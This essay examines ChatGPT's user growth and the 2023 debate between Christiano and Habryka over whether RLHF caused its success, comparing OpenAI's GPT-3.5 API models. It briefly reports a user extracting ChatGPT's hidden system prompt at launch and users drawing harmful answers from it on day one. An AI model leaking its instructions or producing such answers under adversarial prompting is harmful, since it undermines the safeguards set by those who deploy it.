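Growth sped up until the spring of 2025, slowed from that autumn, and jumped in August and September 2026. OpenAI had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still short of that seven months later. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), an AFP story, cites US media reports that competition had increased. The evidence for the later jump is a statement by Adam Fry, a product lead at OpenAI. He said the company had added about 100 million users in each of two 30-day periods, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The newest count, from a press briefing on 2 December 2026, is again more than 1.2 billion,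 with more than 100 million people paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

The monthly rates are only approximate, because companies announce round numbers some time after passing them. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT at almost 350 million weekly users at the end of November 2024, but OpenAI announced 300 million that December.

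The definition of a user also changed. For the first two anniversaries, Chatterji and colleagues counted only people who had logged in. Their figure of 700 million for July 2025 also includes people without accounts, whom OpenAI had admitted since April 2024. Including them makes the growth after the second anniversary look steeper than it was, but they were a minority of users, so they can't account for most of a doubling in eight months.

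These figures all come from OpenAI, which had reasons to count generously. Weekly users were its guiding measure until December 2026, when Brockman told staff to put revenue first, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*.

### Why monthly and weekly counts don't join up

UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, while OpenAI's figure of 100 million for November 2023 was for weekly users. Many charts of ChatGPT's growth plot both figures on one line, which makes it look as if there was no growth between those months.

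How a monthly count relates to a weekly one depends on how regularly people return. If all of January's 123 million visitors had come every week, the weekly count would also have been 123 million. If each had come in only one week, it would have averaged about 28 million. The two headline figures are therefore consistent with the number of weekly users either falling by about a fifth or more than tripling between January and November.

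Similarweb's own series is a better guide to 2023 because it uses the same units throughout. Monthly unique visitors rose from 123 million in January to 153.7 million in May, while visits rose from 617 million to 1.8 billion. The average visitor therefore went from about 5 visits a month to nearly 12. Similarweb may have revised its methods in between, but a change this large suggests that many of January's visitors were curious first-timers and that by May many were regular users.

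The same confusion returned in 2026, when three different counts each reached a billion users. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*, from a Reuters report, attributes a count of one billion monthly users in May to Sensor Tower, a market research firm, while Mediasat attributes it to OpenAI. On 31 July OpenAI claimed more than a billion "active users" without giving a period, and The Express Tribune notes that this covered all its products, including its programming assistant Codex. ChatGPT didn't pass a billion weekly users until August.

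### The fall in traffic in June 2023

Traffic to ChatGPT's website fell for the first time in June 2023. *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* (Gordon, 2023) reported preliminary Similarweb estimates that visits had dropped 9.7% from May and unique visitors 5.7%. Visits kept falling over the summer, reaching 1.4 billion in August, 22% below May.

The fall in web traffic had several possible explanations. People may have tired of chatbots once the novelty wore off, in which case better answers had little effect on retention and the early numbers mostly measured curiosity. Some may have switched to the iPhone app, which OpenAI released in May and which Similarweb's web-only figures didn't count. A popular theory was that American schoolchildren who used ChatGPT for homework had gone on holiday.

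The recovery suggests that school holidays caused the summer drop. Visits rose to 1.5 billion in September and 1.7 billion in October, and users who had moved to the app or lost interest would have had no particular reason to return to the website in the autumn. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also announced in September that ChatGPT could handle sound and images, which may have brought some people back. Still, if the school calendar can change traffic by a fifth in three months, a change of that size isn't by itself evidence about the quality of the answers.

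### Use per person

Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT's users by sign-up date and tracked the messages each group sent. Messages per weekly user grew consistently in every group, and people who signed up earlier sent more than those who signed up later.

The average number of messages per weekly user can rise without anyone using the product more. Suppose 20 people send 10 messages a day and 80 send one, for an average of 2.8. If 60 of the light users leave, the average rises to 5.5, though nobody has changed their habits. Departures can't be the whole explanation, however. In the paper's data, the earliest cohort's total messages declined somewhat over 2023, began to grow again in late 2024, and by mid-2025 were higher than ever. Since departures can only lower the total from a fixed group, some of these people must have been using ChatGPT much more than before.

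Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth within cohorts to better models and to users slowly discovering what the existing ones could do. Either could raise use steadily, so the growth alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The earliest cohort's total turned upwards only in late 2024, well over a year after these people had signed up. This hints at better models, because a new model or feature could produce such a late turn, while gradual learning alone would not obviously do so. But the total also depends on how many people leave or come back, so the timing is weak evidence.

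More recent data show that individual users do use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covers accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to the end of May. Only accounts from the first six or seven weeks were six months old by then, so the result rests on a narrow group of sign-ups. The sample also excludes people who sent no messages in the 28 days after signing up. And because these users all joined at about the same time, the data can't show whether their use grew because they gained experience or because OpenAI improved ChatGPT over the same months.

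Changes in what people used ChatGPT for give some idea of which improvements mattered. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the number of messages grew more than fivefold, according to Chatterji and colleagues, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of use, and images and other media from 2% to just over 7%. These two categories account for about a third of the additional messages. The ChatGPT of November 2022 could neither search the web nor make pictures. Fry likewise described early use as mostly writing and coding help, and said that people had since moved to topics for which ChatGPT runs a web search. The new features probably contributed less than a third of the additional messages, since people also asked for information before ChatGPT could search. But better models may explain some of the other two thirds, so the one-third figure doesn't cover all the improvements since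 launch.

The original RLHF can explain little of this later growth directly, because newer models had replaced GPT-3.5. Its indirect effect could be larger, if it helped OpenAI attract the users and money that let it build those models. RLHF as a method may also have contributed, since Chatterji and colleagues list it among the usual ways of tuning a chatbot. Each new model changed the pretraining, the tuning and often the features at once, so usage data can't separate their effects.

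### Wider free access

In December 2026, more than 100 million of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users were paying subscribers, or about 8%. The other 92% is only a rough estimate of the share who use ChatGPT because it is free. It is too high because some free users would pay if they had to, and too low because some subscribers would never have tried ChatGPT without a free version.

OpenAI also made free access easier. Until April 2024 everyone needed an account, and afterwards anyone could use ChatGPT without one. OpenAI later added Go, a low-cost plan, alongside the free one. OpenAI's 2026 analysis found the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, a measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. This could be because price mattered a good deal, since a $20 subscription is a larger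 share of income in those places. It could also be because ChatGPT started with few users there, and a small number is easier to multiply.

The later users also differed from the early ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months and 48% did by June 2025. The first 100 million users may have come for different reasons than the next billion, so an estimate of RLHF's effect on one group may not hold for the other.

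### What a growth curve can show about causes

Because a weekly total mixes new and returning users, very different products can have the same one. Suppose that $n$ new people arrive every week and a fraction $r$ of each week's users return the next. Then the number of users settles at

$$U = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

A chatbot that gains 20 million new users a week and keeps 80% of its users from one week to the next levels off at 100 million weekly users. So does one that gains 50 million and keeps 50%. The two reach the same total even though the first may give much better answers and the second may only have had more publicity. Real growth is less regular, so there are more ways for different causes to produce the same curve.

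Cohort data can separate people signing up from people coming back, but the published data do so only partly. Chatterji and colleagues report messages per user for each cohort starting 90 days after its sign-up period ended. Most people who disliked their first few answers would probably have left by then, so the series would miss many of the users lost to poor tuning. The paper does not give the share of new users who came back after a week or a month.

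A usage curve is more useful for judging the effect of a cause that starts or stops at a known date while little else changes. The summer of 2023 comes close, because traffic fell and recovered at about the same times that schools closed and reopened. RLHF, however, was part of ChatGPT from the first day. It reached the general public on 30 November 2022 together with the chat window, the dialogue tuning and the free price, so any of them could have caused the jump in users that followed.

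## The 2023 dispute over whether RLHF made ChatGPT succeed

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published on 25 January 2023, he defended that work against the criticism that it had made AI systems more profitable and so hastened dangerous ones. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples, worked nearly as well, and cruder methods could fix many obvious problems.

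Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, replied that he couldn't see how Christiano believed this just after ChatGPT's success. The two argued about it in the comments, where others joined in. Christiano had helped develop RLHF, and Habryka had spent two years telling people that it removed an obstacle to selling AI, so both had something to defend. Neither had data on users. They were trying to estimate ChatGPT's effect on AI investment, which Habryka put at about $10 billion and Christiano eventually accepted as 2–5% of a broadly defined total. Their arguments about causes also apply to users, though the shares needn't be the same.

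### Habryka's argument

Habryka's first comment amounts to this:

1. RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.
2. A year and a half passed between the two releases, and nobody had a comparable success in that time.
3. No other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.
4. So most of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF, and it would not have happened soon anyway.

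He later put RLHF's share at 50% or more.

The first premise is false. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT from GPT-3.5, not GPT-3. Habryka allowed for some updates to GPT-3 but guessed that none were major, and Christiano replied that capabilities had increased significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on dialogues, gave it a chat window and made it free to use. If "RLHF" means the whole tuning pipeline, the premise is closer to true, but it still leaves out the new base model and the free website. Comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes.

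The second premise has a smaller error in that it understates the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in June 2020, nearly two and a half years before ChatGPT. The longer gap makes it more striking that nobody had built a popular chatbot on GPT-3, but it also left more time for things other than RLHF to change.

Habryka's conclusion could still be right despite both corrections. It depends on how ChatGPT compares with a free chatbot that OpenAI might have built from GPT-3.5 using supervised fine-tuning alone. If that chatbot would have had less than half of ChatGPT's impact, Habryka is right about RLHF's share. He gave no reason to think so in his opening comment, but he soon identified this question as the likely crux.

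In February, after Reuters reported the UBS estimate of 100 million users, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. The report was a reason to think that the total impact was larger, but not that RLHF accounted for a larger share of it. An improved chat window or a lower price could equally have attracted those users.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano explained ChatGPT's reception differently:

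1. The supervised and RLHF versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to developers (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) differed only modestly.
2. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with end users, and had made it much easier for people to try.
3. People hadn't appreciated the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so an accessible chatbot surprised them and went viral.
4. Any large differences in capability probably came from improvements unrelated to RLHF.
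5. So supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

The third premise fits what happened at OpenAI, where staff who were used to GPT-4 underestimated the public's reaction to an older model. It also implies that much of the effect was temporary, since Christiano thought GPT-4's release would probably have corrected people's views anyway.

Christiano's argument is weakest where it infers a modest difference in public response from a modest difference in answers. When users recruit other users, a small improvement in the answers they share can multiply the total number of users, so the first premise could be true and the conclusion false. The second premise also supports him less than it seems to, because OpenAI's trainers ranked answers taken from conversations with the chatbot, which made RLHF part of the training for conversation. His argument therefore requires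 most of the benefit of that training to have come from the written dialogues.

According to a commenter who cited OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002, one of the two models he compared, on answers that human reviewers rated highly. This is supervised fine-tuning, but like RLHF it uses human judgements of the model's own answers. A small gap between the two models would suggest that reinforcement learning added little, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI could have done without the ratings.

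Christiano wrote that supervised fine-tuning was simply worse than RLHF, and that OpenAI had surely collected supervised data as well. He and Habryka disagreed about how much worse it was, and about how much the difference mattered once the chatbot was free and on the web. Christiano also thought that he gave more weight to fundamentals in general, while Habryka saw events as more contingent. This probably explains why each found the other's estimate implausible before they had compared any details.

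### The interface or the answers

Another commenter thought that most of the excitement came from a chat interface that was convenient, easy to use and free. They guessed that a random journalist or venture capitalist would find a chatbot built with a mixture of imitation and clever prompting about as cool as one built with RLHF.

That may well be right about journalists and investors, who could be impressed by a few good answers. It is less likely to be right about people deciding whether to use the chatbot every day, since they will see many more of its failures.

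One user replied that he had generated dialogues with text-davinci-002 several times and run some small Turing tests, with unimpressive results, and that he found ChatGPT qualitatively better at dialogue on the day it came out. He granted that he might have prompted the older model badly. His experience is evidence against the view that only the interface had changed, because he had already been willing to put up with the old one. But ChatGPT had dialogue tuning as well as RLHF, so we can't tell which accounts for the improvement he noticed. Someone else in the discussion found ChatGPT roughly on par with text-davinci-003, more annoying, and worse in its interface. Experienced API users evidently didn't all see the chat window as an improvement, although they were a tiny and unusual part of ChatGPT's eventual audience.

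People had a similar exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread titled *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* As one participant understood it, GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT could, especially after InstructGPT, but it took "more intentional wrangling". On this view, ChatGPT mainly offered a more accessible interface. Another participant agreed and said the key difference was public attention.

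But how much wrangling a model needs depends partly on its tuning. With a base model, the user has to write a prompt for which the desired answer is a likely continuation, whereas a tuned model usually attempts what the user asks. Putting a chat window in front of GPT-3 would have spared people the Playground's settings, but they would still have had to write such prompts. Some of the convenience that these commenters credit to the interface therefore came from training, though supervised fine-tuning could have supplied much of it.

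### Whether supervised fine-tuning was an adequate substitute

Habryka doubted that supervised training could have replaced RLHF, mainly because he thought RLHF could train a model towards a wider range of goals than supervised examples can. One such goal was avoiding controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. If he was right, a chatbot without RLHF would still have made the kind of statements that caused earlier chatbots to fail.

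Christiano rejected both the diagnosis and the remedy. He replied that supervised data gives far finer control over what a model does, and that earlier chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

The two seem to mean different things by control. A trainer who writes an example answer chooses every word of it but doesn't identify any bad answer to avoid. A trainer who ranks the model's own answers marks down faults the model actually has, including ones nobody anticipated. Written examples are therefore better for specifying what to say in a known situation, while rankings are better for suppressing unexpected faults. Keeping a public chatbot out of trouble depends heavily on suppressing those unexpected faults, so Habryka has the stronger argument here, at least in theory, though neither man cited a measurement.

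RLHF gave OpenAI only rough control. The blog Astral Codex Ten described ChatGPT giving an inoffensive but false answer when asked whether men are taller than women on average. The blog also reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had needed 6,000 examples of errors to halve the failure rate of a model that wrote fan fiction. OpenAI could collect far more examples, but had not done so by the launch.

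A weak model can also be offensive, so Christiano and Habryka could both have been describing the earlier chatbots' failures correctly. Telling the two explanations apart requires a chatbot with a strong model and poor control, and Habryka soon argued that Microsoft had released one in Bing Chat.

One commenter guessed that RLHF might be only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers but considerably better at avoiding bad ones, and that companies might decide whether to release a product largely on the bad ones. This would reconcile much of the evidence. Another participant objected that how much bad answers matter depends on the use. He generated five answers to a prompt and kept the best, so the worst didn't matter to him.

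Someone who can choose among several answers hardly notices when a chatbot improves. If each answer independently has a 50% chance of being useful, five attempts give at least one useful answer 97% of the time. Raising the chance to 60% increases this only to 99%.

A user who wants to embarrass the company also needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing something outrageous, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%, but if 1,000 people each make 100 attempts, around 95 of them will still succeed. Users did get harmful answers out of ChatGPT on its first day, and OpenAI kept it open. So OpenAI could tolerate some bad answers, and Habryka's argument depends on whether a supervised chatbot would have produced more than it could tolerate.

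### Whether others would soon have used RLHF anyway

Even if Habryka was right that supervised fine-tuning was a poor substitute for RLHF, somebody else might have used RLHF a few months later, in which case it might explain little of ChatGPT's adoption in the long run. Christiano thought people were certain to adopt RLHF at some point. His group had worked on it before it mattered commercially, but he thought others would have done so once it did.

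Christiano supported this with the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unpersuaded. He thought Schulman was motivated by safety and would have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted that, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman is a poor test in any case, because he and Christiano both co-wrote the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.), so his example doesn't show what people unconnected to Christiano's work would have done.

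Christiano also argued more generally that if people had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason was that cruder alternatives worked just as well, not that nobody had tried it. On this view, if RLHF was clearly better, somebody would have found it anyway, and if it wasn't, ChatGPT could have succeeded without it, so its lasting effect is small either way. The argument leaves out how long finding it would have taken. Companies can overlook a useful method for years, and Christiano himself recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical.

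Habryka's original claim that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI was too strong. A 2023 MIT essay, *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, lists DeepMind's Sparrow alongside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as products of RLHF. But Habryka also asked for examples of RLHF teams at organisations Christiano hadn't influenced, and Sparrow doesn't meet that stricter test. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort to fine-tune language models, later moved to DeepMind and co-wrote the Sparrow paper. Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei came from the same small group. As Christiano's manager in 2017, he had persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it.

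There were signs that outsiders would have become interested in RLHF. Soon after InstructGPT came out, the post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the method even to people who cared only about capabilities, since a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters could match an untuned one with 175 billion. Replacing a model with one a hundredth of its size would save a company a great deal on computing, so the incentive to use RLHF was public months before ChatGPT.

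RLHF spread quickly after ChatGPT's launch. By July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) described it as a key component of leading models, including Google's Bard. That October, Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023) reported that previously sceptical companies such as Cohere were trying hard to hire engineers for it. This shows that rivals could adopt RLHF within a year once they wanted to, but it is poor evidence that they would have wanted to without ChatGPT's example. Cohere's earlier scepticism suggests that it might have waited.

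The length of the delay determines how much adoption is at stake. Suppose that without RLHF the same product would have arrived $d$ months later and then grown exactly as ChatGPT did. If $N(t)$ is the number of users at time $t$, the share that RLHF explains is

$$1 - \frac{N(t-d)}{N(t)}$$

Suppose that without RLHF, ChatGPT would have launched six months later and grown at the same pace. RLHF then explains all of its users in January 2023. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in early October 2025 and 500 million six months earlier, so RLHF explains about 38% of the October total. That share falls to roughly 23% by late September 2026. The two later estimates would be too high if a product launched late with stronger models might have caught up faster, but a rival could also have used those six months to win users whom OpenAI never got back, which would make them too low.

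### What the participants said later

Christiano maintained his position in a footnote he added to the post after September 2023, where he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He still thought RLHF was great, but wrote that people overestimate how much it changes systems' behavior in practice, compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used.

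He was responding partly to Habryka and partly to Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) argued that practical alignment work speeds up AI by making it attractive to customers and investors. He wrote that AI would still be getting minor mentions deep inside the New York Times if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it posted racist messages. Nielsen's comparison supports the view that a chatbot has to behave acceptably to succeed. It is weak evidence about RLHF in particular, because OpenAI's most likely alternative was a supervised chatbot with a content filter, and nobody in the dispute expected that to behave like Tay. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) maintained that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, which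 again concerns alignment work as a whole.

In February 2023, Habryka took Bing Chat's troubles as confirmation that supervised fine-tuning was not an economically viable substitute for RLHF. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing Chat with more supervised training and no RLHF, its errors would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

### What each side predicts

Apart from that bet, neither man set out predictions for particular cases. Their arguments nevertheless imply different results.

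| Case | If Habryka is right | If Christiano is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models before ChatGPT | The RLHF version is much better for conversation than the supervised one | The two are similar, and neither becomes popular without a free chat product |
| Experiments on the same base model | RLHF wins clearly, above all in avoiding bad answers | RLHF wins by a modest margin |
| Other chatbots | Strong models without RLHF fail with the public or have to be withdrawn | Strong models with good dialogue tuning succeed if they are free and early |
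| Bing Chat | More supervised training can't fix it | Better supervised data could largely fix it |
| Live tests on users | Preference tuning greatly increases the share who come back | It increases the share only a little |

Habryka and Christiano both expect that few members of the public used text-davinci-002, Habryka because it lacked RLHF and Christiano because it lacked a free chat product, so low public use would not help decide between them. A popular chatbot with RLHF, a strong model and a free website would not help either. The most useful case would be a free chatbot with a model as good as GPT-3.5 and careful dialogue tuning but no RLHF, released before the public had seen ChatGPT.

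The truth could also lie between the two positions. If such a chatbot would have attracted 70% as many users as ChatGPT did, RLHF would explain 30% of the adoption. That is well below Habryka's half, but large enough that it is hard to call the two outcomes "very similar".

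## GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT: similar models without the free chat product

OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3.5 models for more than eight months when it released ChatGPT. Altman later recalled that OpenAI had "the model for ChatGPT in the API" for about ten months, and said he had expected somebody else to build a chat product with it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that "the same basic models" had been available to developers for almost a year. The general public took little notice of these models, but they differed from ChatGPT in their tuning as well as in lacking a free chat window. Until two days before the launch, none of the GPT-3.5 models on offer had gone through RLHF, so the lack of public interest in them doesn't show that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's adoption.

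### The models OpenAI offered

| Model | In the API from | Base model | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | June 2020 | GPT-3 | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | By November 2021 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on written examples |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on written examples and highly rated model answers |
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | None |
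| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning on written examples and highly rated model answers |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (the ChatGPT model) | 1 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Dialogue tuning, including RLHF |

OpenAI described how it trained these models in an index it published for researchers in the autumn of 2022, which the Chinese website cfanz.cn reproduces. It trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method it called "FeedME", which used model answers only if labelers had rated them 7 out of 7.

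OpenAI released GPT-3.5 models through its API without calling them GPT-3.5. On 15 March 2022 (the date given in the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*), it announced text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 as new versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its model for programming. The announcement was about a feature for editing and inserting text. OpenAI disclosed only in the index that code-davinci-002 was the base model for text-davinci-002 and that both belonged to a new series. It had sold its new base model as a coding tool and called the tuned version GPT-3, which supports Christiano's view that people hadn't appreciated the progress since GPT-3.

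For much of 2022, many outsiders mistakenly believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF, and OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for the models in its API, with a sidenote that these used a "similar but slightly different" method. In the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a writer who had attributed the model's odd behaviour to RLHF for months, without anyone objecting, corrects the mistake. Another post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deception. One commenter there gave what seems a fairer account, that OpenAI told no explicit lie but did little to clear up the confusion.

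The correction matters because if a strong model with RLHF but no free chat product had stayed obscure, that would have been strong evidence against RLHF as an explanation for ChatGPT's adoption. text-davinci-002 had neither RLHF nor a free chat product, so its obscurity is weaker evidence.

Text-davinci-002 may not have been entirely free of RLHF's influence, however. Leike said the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 picked up some of RLHF's effects by imitating their answers.

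Altman's figure of ten months is imprecise. Ten months before the launch was the end of January 2022, when OpenAI released text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) arrived in mid-March, eight and a half months before ChatGPT. The two models are easy to confuse, and *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022) gives the January date for text-davinci-002.

The claim that ChatGPT had the same base model as InstructGPT is slightly uncertain. Fedus told Heaven that OpenAI had tuned both from the same language model. But soon after the launch, a user got ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions, which Thompson reproduces, and they listed September 2021 as the end of its training data. OpenAI's documentation, in a Chinese copy at dao-ai, lists June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI may have trained the base model a little further on newer text, or one of the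 dates may be wrong. Either way, three more months of text would hardly explain the public's response.

### What a member of the public needed

People who wanted to use GPT-3 had to join a waiting list until 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) then opened the API to anyone in a supported country, just over a year before ChatGPT launched.

*How to use the GPT-3 language model* (Willison, June 2022) explained how to sign up. A new user needed an email address and a phone that could receive text messages, and got $18 of credit that expired after three months. The Playground had a text box, a Submit button, and a panel of settings that Willison left alone for 99% of his queries. To carry on a conversation, the user typed below the model's answer and pressed Submit again.

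The Playground wasn't hard to use, but people had to know it existed and was meant for them. Willison wrote his guide after asking on Twitter whether people had tried GPT-3. By far the most popular answer was that they didn't know how to. He blamed OpenAI for marketing GPT-3 as an API, which made it sound like a lot of work to use. A Twitter poll is poor evidence about the general public. Still, people who follow a programmer's account probably know more about software than most, so if many of them were put off, others would have been too.

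OpenAI charged by the token for both the user's text and the model's, but free credit made price less of an obstacle to a first visit. FindAIList, a directory of AI models, lists text-davinci-002 at $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. Thompson records a 66% price cut on 1 September 2022, so the earlier price was about $0.06. At that price, the $18 free credit covered 300,000 tokens, or roughly 225,000 words. Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API* likewise equates the credit with about three novels.

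Conversations used up the credit much faster than single requests. The model keeps nothing between requests, so each new message has to go in with everything that came before it. Suppose each exchange adds 250 tokens. OpenAI would then charge for 250 tokens the first time, 500 the next, and so on, and fifteen exchanges would cost

$$250 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 15) = 30{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

although the finished conversation is only 3,750 tokens long. That comes to $1.80 at the earlier price and $0.60 at the later one. The trial credit therefore covered ten such conversations before September 2022 and thirty afterwards. A curious visitor could have tried GPT-3.5 for a week without paying anything, while someone who wanted several long conversations a day would soon have had to pay.

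ChatGPT also required an OpenAI account. The sign-up and the price can therefore explain little of the difference in first visits, except through what people believed about them, since "free" is easier to understand than a credit against a price per token.

### Talking to GPT-3 in the Playground

The developers who enjoyed chatting with GPT-3 in the Playground stood out because the model had few other successes. In his 2025 talk at Sequoia Capital, Altman recalled that most of the world ignored GPT-3 when it came out. He remembered companies building real businesses only on copywriting, and apart from that he thought conversation was the API's only "killer use".

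Altman said that GPT-3 was bad at chat because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to use RLHF to make it easy to talk to. He credited RLHF with improving conversation, but nobody has said how many people enjoyed chatting with GPT-3 without it. Those who did had all taken the trouble to get API access, so they were probably more patient with bad answers than later ChatGPT users.

### GPT-3's million sign-ups

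On 22 June 2022 Altman tweeted that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had passed a million sign-ups, and that GPT-3 had taken about 24 months to reach a million. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 could become OpenAI's first money printer* also gives his figures of two and a half months for DALL-E and six months for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. ChatGPT took five days to reach a million registered users. People often compare GPT-3's two years with ChatGPT's five days to show what a chat product could do.

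People counted as sign-ups had not necessarily used the product. OpenAI was admitting about 1,000 people a week to DALL-E at the time, or about 11,000 over two and a half months, so nearly all of DALL-E's million sign-ups must have been people waiting for access. OpenAI later invited a million people from the waiting list. GPT-3's million may also include people from its waiting list. When OpenAI ended that list in November 2021, it spoke of "tens of thousands of developers", so most of the million either joined in the next seven months or had signed up without getting access. Thompson's description of them as "subscribed users" is too strong.

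It is hard to say how much faster ChatGPT grew than GPT-3, because the answer depends on when GPT-3's first million users signed up. ChatGPT gained its first million at 200,000 a day. GPT-3 gained its first million at about 1,400 a day if sign-ups were spread over two years, or about 4,600 a day if they all came after the queue ended. ChatGPT therefore grew between about 40 and 150 times as fast. Both ends of that range probably overstate the difference, because ChatGPT's figure may include people who already had OpenAI accounts, and almost any product gains users faster in its launch week than over a longer period.

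The count of sign-ups also leaves out everyone who used GPT-3 through another company's product. Thompson quotes OpenAI saying in March 2021 that GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day. Even with 100,000 developers, that would be 45,000 words per developer each day, so most of the text must have come from applications they had built. GPT-3 may well have had a large audience that used it as a copywriting tool rather than as something to talk to.

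### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

For two days, OpenAI offered a GPT-3.5 model with RLHF but no chat product. VentureBeat reported that the company announced text-davinci-003 on Monday 28 November and ChatGPT that Wednesday. Text-davinci-003 cost the same as the previous model. Two days is far too short to learn whether the public would have adopted it, but text-davinci-003 can still show what RLHF added to the answers.

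Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares the new model with text-davinci-002 on several tasks. Scale had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback and was advertising its own software for comparing models, so it had an interest in finding a difference. But it also reported a task on which the new model did worse.

| Task | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
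| Sorting 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral, with four worked examples in the prompt | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
| The same reviews with no examples | More than 30% less accurate than text-davinci-003 | About as accurate as text-davinci-002 with examples |
| Explaining a classification (100 outputs) | Judges preferred it about 25% of the time, with one example in the prompt | Judges preferred it about 75% of the time, with no example |
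| Average length of a one-sentence summary | 23 words | 42 words |
| Rhyming poems | Mostly failed to rhyme | Rhymed |

With worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differed by eleven reviews out of 250, which could easily be chance. Without examples, the gap was large. If text-davinci-003 got about 92% right, text-davinci-002 got roughly 60% to 70%, depending on whether the 30% difference Scale reported is in percentage points or relative.

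The advantage of text-davinci-003 over text-davinci-002 was greatest when users asked for something without giving examples, as most new ChatGPT users would. An experienced developer could get much the same performance from text-davinci-002 by writing a better prompt, such as one that included examples. This may be why API users disagreed so much about how new ChatGPT was.

The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) compares how two models answered a question about which frameworks could run the server side of a web application, and the pros and cons of each. Text-davinci-002 named three frameworks and said that each had its own pros and cons, while text-davinci-003 listed the pros and cons of each framework in turn. The older model's answer showed some of the relevant knowledge but didn't do what the user wanted. The example is consistent with Leike's remark that the new model scored higher on human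 preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable".

Some of the advantage may come from length. Over a sample of 60 articles, text-davinci-003's summaries were about 65% longer. Scale thought the extra text was usually worth having but also called the results wordy. OpenAI's trainers had preferred longer answers, and if Scale's judges did too, part of the 75% reflects length rather than better reasoning.

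Rhyme is easier to judge because anyone can tell whether a poem has it. Songs and poems were among the first things people shared from ChatGPT, so better rhyming could have affected how its answers spread. But text-davinci-003 may have learned to rhyme from newer training data rather than from RLHF. OpenAI noted in its index that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so models with different training methods could also differ in their data.

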